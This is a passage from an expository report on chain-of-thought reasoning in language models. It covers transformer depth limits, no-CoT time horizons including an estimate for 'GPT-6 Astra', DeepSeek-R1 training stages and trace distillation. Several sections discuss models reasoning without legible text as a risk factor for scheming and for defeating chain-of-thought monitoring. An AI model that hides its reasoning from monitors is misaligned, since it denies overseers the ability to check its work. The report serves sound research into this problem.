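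For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the chain has at most

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

steps, where T is the number of tokens in the input. The logarithm comes from attention, which sums over all the earlier tokens. At the model's maximum input length the total is 11,662, and halving the length would save only 20 steps. So a model that reads twice as much text gets hardly any more steps in which to think about it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses an automatic version of the count, which gives somewhat looser bounds, and arrives at 21,235 steps for one of the newer Gemma 4 models.

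Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They find that the depth of open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. If models have become much better at answering without written steps, most of them must have learned to use roughly the same depth better.

### Problems that a fixed depth can solve

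Theorists usually study what a model can compute as inputs grow longer while the number of layers stays fixed. The answer involves a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates can do simple logic and test thresholds, such as whether at least half of their inputs are on.

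*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. TC⁰ includes sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers, because a circuit can split the work into parts and do them at the same time. It probably doesn't include problems in which every step depends on the one before. Most computer scientists believe TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these problems belong to, but nobody has proved it.

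Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes when the model can write. Their transformer reads an input of n tokens, writes t(n) intermediate tokens and then answers. If CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve in this way, then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side means that whatever a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in t(n) steps, some transformer can do with about t(n) written tokens. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine, and attention looks up what the machine last stored in the relevant place. The right side means that a transformer can't solve problems that need much more than t(n) + log n units of memory. The results for different lengths of chain are:

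| Tokens written for an input of length n | What transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Sorting a list |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with log n memory | Probably not finding out whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more | Following cups through a list of swaps |
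| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly what a computer can solve in polynomial time | Checking whether a list of facts and if-then rules contradicts itself |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Five cups in a row have 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can keep track of their order.

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem where such a short chain would help, and a stronger result shows that transformers with logarithmic chains stay inside TC⁰. In theory, then, a chain this short adds no fundamental power, and the chain has to grow faster than log n to add any. A chain that grows as a high power of n would take far too much computation to run in practice.

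The limits in the table apply to ordinary transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results also assume that attention divides its weight evenly among the best-matching tokens and ignores all the others, that each position looks only at earlier positions and not at itself, and that the network can normalise a chosen part of a vector separately. The proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them.

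### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps them eight times. The instructions name positions, so "1 and 2" means swapping whichever cups are then in the first two places. A model that writes down the state produces a new row after every swap:

| Swap | Positions | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
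| 3 | 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | D E B C A |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | D C B E A |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | A C B E D |
| 7 | 3 and 5 | A C D E B |
| 8 | 2 and 3 | A D C E B |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one instruction. The work per token stays the same however long the list gets, and the chain grows in proportion to the list, which is the linear case in the theorem.

A model that has to answer in one pass can't go through the swaps like this unless it has enough layers for all of them. But it can combine swaps before it knows where any cup is. Swaps 1 and 2 together make one rearrangement, 2 5 3 4 1, in which the first place receives the cup from place 2, the second receives the cup from place 5, and so on. Swaps 3 and 4 make 4 2 1 3 5, swaps 5 and 6 make 5 4 3 2 1, and swaps 7 and 8 make 1 5 2 4 3. The network can compute all four rearrangements at the same time.

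In the second round, it combines the first two rearrangements into 4 5 2 3 1 and the last two into 5 1 4 2 3. In the third, it combines those into 1 4 3 5 2. Applying this to A B C D E gives A D C E B, the same row as before. Eight swaps take three rounds, 1,000 would take 10, and a million would take 20.

The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so some lists will be too long for a network with a fixed number of layers to handle this way. If the usual conjectures are right, no other method would let such a network handle lists of every length. The difficulty starts at five cups, because threshold circuits of a fixed depth can handle a list of any length when there are four or fewer.

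A model that can in theory write the state down won't necessarily do so accurately, as Guo and colleagues found with their similar row-sorting puzzle.

### How much a few more layers help

The pairing method also shows why a little extra depth can go a long way. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can solve any problem of this kind if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. They count the layers exactly. For a list of n items, it is enough to have

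4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight swaps need 17. A model with 32 layers, like some of the smaller open models, has enough for 64 items, and one with 80 layers has enough for about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves give higher figures, 107 and 440,000, but these leave out the rounding.

A similar result holds for graph connectivity, the problem of whether any path leads from one point in a network to another. For the traveller stranded in Denver, this means asking whether any series of flights reaches Boston. The model first marks the pairs of airports with a direct flight, then those at most two flights apart, then four, then eight. With 32 layers it can handle 128 airports. However, the proof assumes that the model has n³ blank tokens as working space for n airports, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 airports. The claim that 80 layers would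 cover two billion points is of no practical use because the working space would be impossibly large.

Making a network wider helps much less than making it deeper. If the depth stays fixed and the width grows no faster than a power of the input length, the transformer remains inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training small networks on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five items. For each network, they measured the longest sequence it could follow with at least 95% accuracy, taking the best of several training runs. According to the curves they fitted, a network with six layers and a width of 512 could follow about 23 rearrangements. Doubling the width raised this to 30, while increasing the depth to 24 layers instead raised it to about 310. Every 4.8 extra layers doubled the length, close to the four layers in the theory.

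These networks were trained only on this task, so the experiment shows that a network can learn the pairing method, but not that a language model will learn it from ordinary text.

If a widely believed conjecture is true, logarithmic depth is not enough to solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One problem that would be out of reach is checking whether a long list of facts and rules, such as "if A and B, then C", contradicts itself. Another, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention and which matters more for agents, is finding the best plan when each action can lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. No one knows how to do most of the work on such problems in parallel, so a model without written steps should eventually fail as the problems get larger. A chain of thought of polynomial length could in principle be enough.

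### From theorems to ordinary questions

None of these theorems gives the input size at which a particular model will fail on a particular task, because they concern inputs that grow without limit and answers that must always be right. A model that succeeds on 98% of lists with 50 swaps doesn't contradict them, and neither does one that solves every list short enough to fit in its context. For the cancelled trip to Boston, the agent has to compare 60 + 100 with 90 + 50. It can do both sums at once, and the whole comparison takes far fewer serial steps than a large model has available. If a model gets it wrong without writing, it probably hasn't learned to do the comparison in one pass.

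The same caution applies to benchmarks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three models with and without a chain of thought. For a Qwen model with about seven billion parameters, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Answering directly | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 23.1 | 91.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 | 84.3 |
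| MMLU (multiple choice on many academic subjects) | 74.1 | 78.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 | 45.7 |

Across the three models, chain of thought added about 60 points on both mathematics tests but only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge. On HumanEval, one model lost 28.7 points and another gained 23.2. The programming results are hard to interpret because a program's earlier lines can help the model write later ones, even when it writes no reasoning first.

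The gains are large where steps build on each other and small where the model mostly has to recall a fact, which seems to be what the theory predicts. The paper also classes GSM8K and MATH as P-complete, which would put them among the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. But that term applies to problems that can be arbitrarily large, and a grade-school word problem is quite short. The figures measure what these models had learned to do in one pass, which may be less than their depth allows.

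### Measuring in human minutes

A score on grade-school problems stops being informative once models get nearly all of them right. To compare weak and strong models on one scale, researchers convert difficulty into the time a person would need. They fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 3 minutes and β is 1, the model gets three-quarters of one-minute questions right and a third of six-minute questions.

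METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed this measure for agents that could reason freely. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt applied it to models answering easy mathematics problems immediately. He wanted a rough measure of how well models can reason without producing text that people can read. He considers this ability an important risk factor for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

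*Think Fast* (June 2026) extended the idea from mathematics to 43 benchmarks and tested 14 models. Most tasks required a model to answer in a single forward pass, which leaves no room for written steps, though a few required a longer answer. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, had a no-CoT time horizon of about 3 minutes. From 2019 to April 2026, the horizon doubled every 373 days.

An earlier study of agents that were allowed to reason while doing software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days. At these rates, the horizon without reasoning would grow about fourfold in two years and the horizon with reasoning about sixteenfold. A plausible explanation is that agents with reasoning can improve in more ways. Models that must answer at once improve only when each forward pass gets better, while agents with reasoning can also learn to write longer chains, correct their mistakes and use tools better.

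The gap between these two numbers is uncertain, though, because the 95% interval for the no-CoT doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182. The two studies also used different tasks, and models may improve at different rates on short questions and software projects, with or without chain of thought.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how many sequential steps a problem takes. A person might need ten minutes to add up 200 prices, but a network can add them in pairs in eight rounds. A riddle that leads from a composer to a birthplace, a river and then a capital city might take a well-informed person one minute, but the model has to find each fact before it can look up the next. A three-minute horizon is therefore an average over questions that place very different demands on a forward pass. A model with that horizon also can't be trusted with three-minute decisions,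 since it would get about half of them wrong.

### GPT-6 Astra

*Think Fast* forecast that no-CoT horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few months later. Greenblatt wrote that the model seemed to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

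The *Think Fast* researchers then ran Astra on their own tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had separately estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. At the trend's doubling time of 373 days, a horizon of 3 minutes in April 2026 would reach 15 minutes in September 2028 and 40 minutes in early 2030. Astra was probably at least two years ahead of that trend, or about one year ahead if its horizon is only 8 minutes.

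The range is wide because the test has too few tasks that Astra fails. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 of the benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four. Researchers need plenty of failures to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. With few failures, small changes in the data or in the shape of the curve can move the estimate a long way.

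The improvement was clearest on tasks that seem to need several dependent steps, where one would expect written steps to matter most. These tasks included the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, questions about causes, and look-ups in which each entry points to the next. They also included the Sally-Anne test, in which one character moves an object while another is away and the model has to work out where the second character will look for it.

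Astra may have seen some of the benchmark questions in training, but this is unlikely to explain the whole jump, because it also does much better than its predecessor on newly invented questions that link several facts together. It still misses some that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so its half-hour horizon on mathematics doesn't carry over to every kind of reasoning.

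The reason Astra gained so much is less clear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling a model's depth helps a great deal on problems whose steps can be combined in pairs. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, going from 32 layers to 64 raises the longest list a model can handle from 64 items to 16,384. When the steps have to come one after another, doubling the depth allows only about twice as many. Outsiders don't know the depths of Astra and GPT-5.5, so they can't tell how much of the difference between the two models comes from depth.

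### Better prediction, better answers

Part of the explanation may be that models have become better at predicting text. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and pre-training reduces it.

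In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report that models with lower pre-training perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the network's design also helped. They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought, although they describe performance without a chain of thought as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

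Better prediction plausibly has this effect because people leave out most of their working when they write. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "With two bags at $50 each, the $60 fare came to $160." The writer did the sum but didn't show it. The model has to do the sum within its forward passes to give "160" a high probability. Text is full of conclusions like this, and a model has to do more of the unwritten working to predict them better.

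The LessWrong user draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and no-CoT performance are related. The post argues that design changes can raise no-CoT performance further, and cites as an example the report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. It also calls on all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done.

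A correlation across models can't show how much perplexity matters by itself. Developers often change size, training data and design together, and any of these could improve both perplexity and performance without written steps. A model could also become better at predicting names and dates without becoming better at arithmetic. But if the link holds, ordinary pre-training would improve the ability to work without written steps even if nobody set out to train it, and a developer couldn't easily make a model a better predictor of text while keeping it dependent on those steps.

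## How much training on traces improves performance

Pre-training gradually enables models to do more without writing out steps, but training on written steps can improve results much faster. On one mathematics contest, fine-tuning on a few thousand traces raised a pretrained model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%. Gains are largest on hard problems with checkable answers and much smaller on questions that mostly test knowledge. Developers usually change several things at once, so it is often difficult to tell how much of a gain comes from the traces.

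### The first gains

Wei and colleagues' eight-example prompt raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from about 18% to 57%. Gains were larger on harder problems and tiny or negative on problems that needed only one operation. The gain on CommonsenseQA was also minimal. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, PaLM scored 75.6% with written steps, compared with a previous best of 69.4%.

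Written steps also helped with problems longer than the examples. Wei and colleagues showed models how to join the last letters of two-word names, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn", and then tested them on names of three and four words. Models that answered directly failed. With written steps, accuracy on the longer names rose with model size, though it stayed lower than on two-word names.

In the same year, Chung and colleagues moved written steps from the prompt into instruction training, which fine-tunes a model to follow requests on many kinds of task. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes their mixture of more than 1,800 tasks, some of which were presented with a chain of thought. The recipe also varied the number of examples in the prompt, swapped inputs and outputs in some tasks, and rebalanced the sources. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from a higher score for the finished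 model what the traces contributed.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives scores for each stage of training R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newer models are far stronger, but these scores show what each kind of training added.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without example traces. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The reward depended only on whether the response had the correct answer and the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%.

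R1-Zero's attempts grew longer throughout training. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. So the model depended on written reasoning, even though nobody had supervised the steps.

However, the base model had probably learned from traces already. DeepSeek found that its pre-training data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as a lot of mathematics and code. To test whether this explained the result, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train an older model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Reinforcement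 learning can therefore improve a model that was never trained on output from reasoning models, though this one had presumably been trained on many solutions written by people.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built R1 to correct these problems, alternating fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. The table gives percentages. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

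| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on thousands of traces | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| R1 after a second round of fine-tuning, on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| Finished R1, after a second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

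The first few thousand traces account for about two-thirds of the total rise on AIME from the base model's 15.6%. Yet the finished R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero, which was trained without example traces. It did worse than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.8%), and on a Chinese mathematics contest (78.8% against 88.1%). The extra stages mainly improved programming, readability and instruction following, and some of those gains must come from the general examples rather than the traces.

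DeepSeek argues that human solutions can even hold a model back, because people tend to leave out the steps where they check and reconsider their work. DeepSeek also found that rewarding the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered performance.

The same base model also underlies DeepSeek-V3, which has no long reasoning phase. Comparing it with R1 shows where reasoning training helps most:

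| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 75.9 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

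The results range from a gain of 40.6 points to a small loss. DeepSeek attributes the modest result on software repair to a lack of reinforcement learning on that task, because each attempt took too long to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so the comparison probably understates the effect of reasoning training.

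On 366 competition mathematics problems, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, which had no comparable reasoning training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Longer answers alone don't explain the difference, because GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME problems rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when DeepSeek let it answer each one 64 times and took the most common answer. In a long trace, a model can go back and correct an earlier mistake, which it can't do across separate attempts.

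### Smaller models trained on R1's traces

DeepSeek then generated 800,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuned several smaller open models on them, without any reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no traces from R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
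| Qwen 1.5B, R1's traces | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, R1's traces | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, R1's traces | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Llama 70B, R1's traces | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much lower in science and programming. This makes sense if training on traces mainly improves how a model works through problems. A small model can learn from traces how to check a calculation, but it still stores far fewer facts about chemistry than a large one.

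At 32 billion parameters, distillation from R1 beat direct reinforcement learning by 25.6 points on AIME and by 17 on programming. This is the best evidence that supervising the steps can improve performance more than rewarding results. R1's traces contain methods that the smaller model might never have found through its own training. But R1 had learned many of those methods through reinforcement learning, so distillation depended on first using reinforcement learning on a large model. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond existing abilities may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

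DeepSeek's early experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning needs a capable starting point. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters wrote longer and longer answers, became repetitive and made no real progress on AIME. Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, so size can't be the whole explanation. It specialised in mathematics, so it probably produced correct solutions more often, giving the reward something to reinforce.

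### How few traces are enough

A base model that is already capable may need very few examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with traces, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15, or to 17 when the software made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye and colleagues report 57.1% on the same contest after training on 817 examples. They argue that the model already has the knowledge from pre-training, and that a few good solutions are enough to show it how to use that knowledge.

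Later results from Hwang and colleagues support this. They fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on newer traces for the s1 questions, and it scored 64.4% on AIME. DeepSeek trained its model of that size on 800 times as many examples, and it scored 72.6%. The two models started from different versions of Qwen, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the other 799,000 examples improved the score.

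Hwang and colleagues also used OpenThoughts3, a public collection of 1.2 million traces. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each dataset, which allows a closer comparison. With the 1,000 s1 examples, the model averaged 63.9% on AIME, GPQA Diamond and a set of 500 competition problems. With 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, it averaged 65.8%, so a hundred times as many traces added less than two points. A model half the size, trained on the same 100,000 examples, averaged 59.0%, so the choice of base model mattered more here than the number of traces.

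Such results may arise because pre-training on ordinary text gives a model most of what it needs, as *LIMO* proposes. Or the base model may have already seen long reasoning traces during pre-training, so that fine-tuning only brings out what it learned from them. The second explanation is harder to rule out for newer models, since the web now contains much AI-written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise concludes that pretrained models have substantial untapped potential, and that hard questions and a reliable checker matter more than large numbers of human-written solutions.

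Whichever explanation is right, the trained model solves problems by writing out steps. Results with small datasets show that developers don't need to supply many steps in training, but the finished model may still need to write them. The s1 model did better when it wrote more steps.

### The same examples with and without traces

None of these experiments compares fine-tuning on traces with fine-tuning on the answers alone for the same questions. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a task outside mathematics. A model receives a question and several documents, which may contradict each other or be out of date. It must either answer with citations or refuse if the evidence is insufficient.

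The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 862 examples. One version of each learned to produce only the final response. The other first wrote a trace in a fixed format, which judged each document and then classified the conflict between them. The test had 736 new examples, of which 128 called for a refusal. The main measure, refusal F1, combines precision P (the share of refusals that were justified) with recall R (the share of necessary refusals that the model made):

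F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a 40-word prompt that never mentioned the trace, the scores on a scale of 0 to 100 were:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Trained on answers only | Trained on traces and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 79.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1 | 74.3 | 88.1 |

Traces added about 14 points for each model. Llama's needless refusals fell from 52 to 17, and its correct refusals rose from 119 to 127 out of 128. But training on answers alone had already added more than 70 points, so most of the improvement didn't require any written reasoning. Prompting was much less effective than either kind of training. The untrained Llama model scored 30.2 with a few worked examples in the prompt.

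The benefit also varied with the measure. With traces, the share of claims that a cited document supported rose 14 to 15 points. The share of questions on which the model's own conclusion was correct rose 7.3 points for Qwen but only 1.7 for Llama, which is within the test's margin of error.

The comparison is more closely matched than most, but the models trained on traces had 3–6% more source examples and over 20% more training rows, some of which taught them to judge documents or classify conflicts as separate tasks. More importantly, every trace included labels showing which documents supported an answer, and the answer-only version never received those labels. The 14-point difference could therefore come partly from the extra information rather than from writing it out before answering. Mishra and colleagues plan to separate the two effects with an experiment that supplies the same labels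 without the full trace.

### What reasoning training is worth in computing power

A gain of 10 points can be trivial on an easy test and enormous on a hard one. Epoch AI therefore asks how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to do as well as a reasoning model. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of several models against the computing power that went into training them. The compute-equivalent gain is then

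G = C* / C

where C is the training compute of the model without reasoning, and C* is the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. For OpenAI's o1 compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, G is about 9. Across several pairs of models and three tests of science and mathematics, the estimates mostly lie between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute, so it was a very good bargain.

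Part of this gain comes from generating more text at the time of use. Epoch AI tried to separate this effect from that of training by treating Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off, and turning it on improved results by a similar factor again. If the total gain is tenfold, each part would contribute a factor of about three. However, this comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking off.

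The estimate is also rough because Epoch AI had few data points and outsiders don't know exactly which base model each reasoning model came from. Fitting one curve to models of different ages doesn't account for other improvements in training methods, which could make the estimate too low. "Reasoning training" includes both fine-tuning on traces and reinforcement learning, so the factor of 10 doesn't measure the effect of supervising steps alone.

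### How far the gains extend

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and ran their own tests on 14 models. They found that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The 2026 tests described earlier fit the same pattern, with large gains in mathematics and small ones on multiple-choice questions.

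In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling a model to think step by step still helps. They put each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions to eight models, 25 times per model. For models without built-in reasoning, the instruction raised average performance by 4.4% to 13.5% compared with asking for an immediate answer. It also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. For reasoning models, average performance changed by about 3% in either direction, while responses took 20–80% longer.

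This is good evidence that adding "think step by step" to the prompt no longer improves a reasoning model's performance much, but weak evidence about the value of reasoning, because such a model has already learned to reason before it answers. Many of the other models also wrote out steps when the researchers didn't tell them whether to do so.

Training seems to help with a wider range of questions than prompting does. On the law questions in MMLU-Pro, R1 scored 66.7% and V3 scored 55.1%, a larger gain than in mathematics, where V3 had less room to improve. In its supplement, DeepSeek calls the improvement outside science and engineering surprising and suggests that long reasoning helps the model understand the question. Other differences in training could also have contributed. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found essentially no improvement on about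 10% of the benchmarks it tracks, and gains of more than five points on most of the rest. The reasoning models were essentially no better at guessing where a photograph was taken, and only a little better on a test of creative writing.

Mishra and colleagues also found gains in deciding whether evidence is good enough, a task that involves no arithmetic. Still, most benchmarks have short answers that are easy to mark, and developers can most easily train a model to reason on such tasks. The average gain on published benchmarks is therefore likely to be higher than the gain across the full variety of work people would give a general agent.

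### Losing the habit

Companies often fine-tune a small reasoning model on their own examples, which usually contain requests and responses but no reasoning traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, show that this can quickly make a model stop producing valid traces, meaning ones that are complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer. They fine-tuned four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on chemistry questions and measured how often each model produced a valid trace throughout training.

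On new chemistry questions, two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing any valid traces. Their accuracy still kept improving and reached 50–57%, so checking only the answers would have missed the change. But the training responses gave an explanation before each final answer, so the models could still write some steps without a separate trace.

The damage can spread to other subjects. After the same training, Qwen3-8B produced a valid trace on only 60% of GSM8K problems, and its accuracy there was 80%. It was right on 98% of the problems with a valid trace, which implies that it was right on only about 53% of the rest. Some of those may have been harder problems, so the lack of valid traces may not explain the whole gap. But the 98% suggests that the model had kept its ability to reason and was using it less often.

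When training examples have no trace, a developer can either include an empty reasoning block or leave the block out, and this choice made a large difference. On GSM8K, a Llama model distilled from R1 gave valid traces 100% of the time after training with empty blocks but only 58% of the time after training without them. Qwen3-8B did better without the blocks. Both models did worse with their own default format.

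The simplest fix is to keep the empty block but leave it out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to write nothing there. This preserved most of the valid traces on mathematics and code for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, although Qwen3-8B then learned less chemistry. Twist and colleagues also tried adding traces written by GPT-5 mini. That worked well for three of the four models, but Olmo-3-7B produced valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems, mostly because it didn't finish the traces it began.

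## Which features of a trace do the teaching

Besides valid steps, a reasoning trace has an order, a style, habitual phrases such as "Wait", and many tokens, and any of these could help explain why training on traces works. Statistical theory gives good reason to think that correct steps are useful, but experiments with altered traces show that they can't be the whole explanation.

### What a written step rules out

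Different procedures can give the same answer to most questions, so a model trained only on answers needs many examples to tell a right procedure from a wrong one. Suppose a model is learning to choose flights for passengers with bags, and two procedures fit its examples so far. The right one allows for the free bag included in an economy fare, while the wrong one charges for every bag. The free bag seldom changes which flight is best, so the two procedures choose the same flight on 98% of trips. But the totals in their traces differ on half of all trips.

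If m training examples show only the chosen flight, the chance that the wrong procedure fits all of them is 0.98ᵐ. It takes 228 examples to bring this below 1%. If the examples also show the totals, the chance is 0.5ᵐ, and seven examples are enough.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this idea into a general measure. For two procedures h₁ and h₂, the CoT information is

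I(h₁, h₂) = −log P(h₁ and h₂ give the same steps and the same answer)

which is 0.69 in the flight example. To get a model that answers wrongly at most a fraction ε of the time, training has to rule out every procedure with a higher error rate. I(ε) is the CoT information between the right procedure and whichever of those wrong ones is hardest to tell apart from it. With |H| candidate procedures and an accepted failure probability of δ, a sufficient number of examples is

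answers only: m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / ε

steps and answers: m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

With a million candidates, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the first formula gives 921 examples. If I(ε) is 0.69, the second gives 27. I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so in this setting correct steps can't increase the number of examples needed, though steps unrelated to the answer don't reduce it.

The value of written steps varies greatly with the task. Altabaa and colleagues tested the theory on finite-state machines that read ten symbols and then accept or reject the sequence, with traces that list the states the machine passed through. The theory predicted that a learner with traces would need about 600 times fewer examples to learn the machine perfectly, and the measured reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For a different procedure, which calculates each new bit from the previous eight, the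 predicted reduction was sixfold and the simulated one about fivefold.

The theory also shows how training on traces can do harm. It normally assumes that at least one candidate procedure reproduces the training traces exactly. If none does, matching the steps more closely can make the answers less accurate. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which answers alone would be enough to learn the task, but training on the traces does not guarantee that the model will learn it.

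### Facts that seldom appear together

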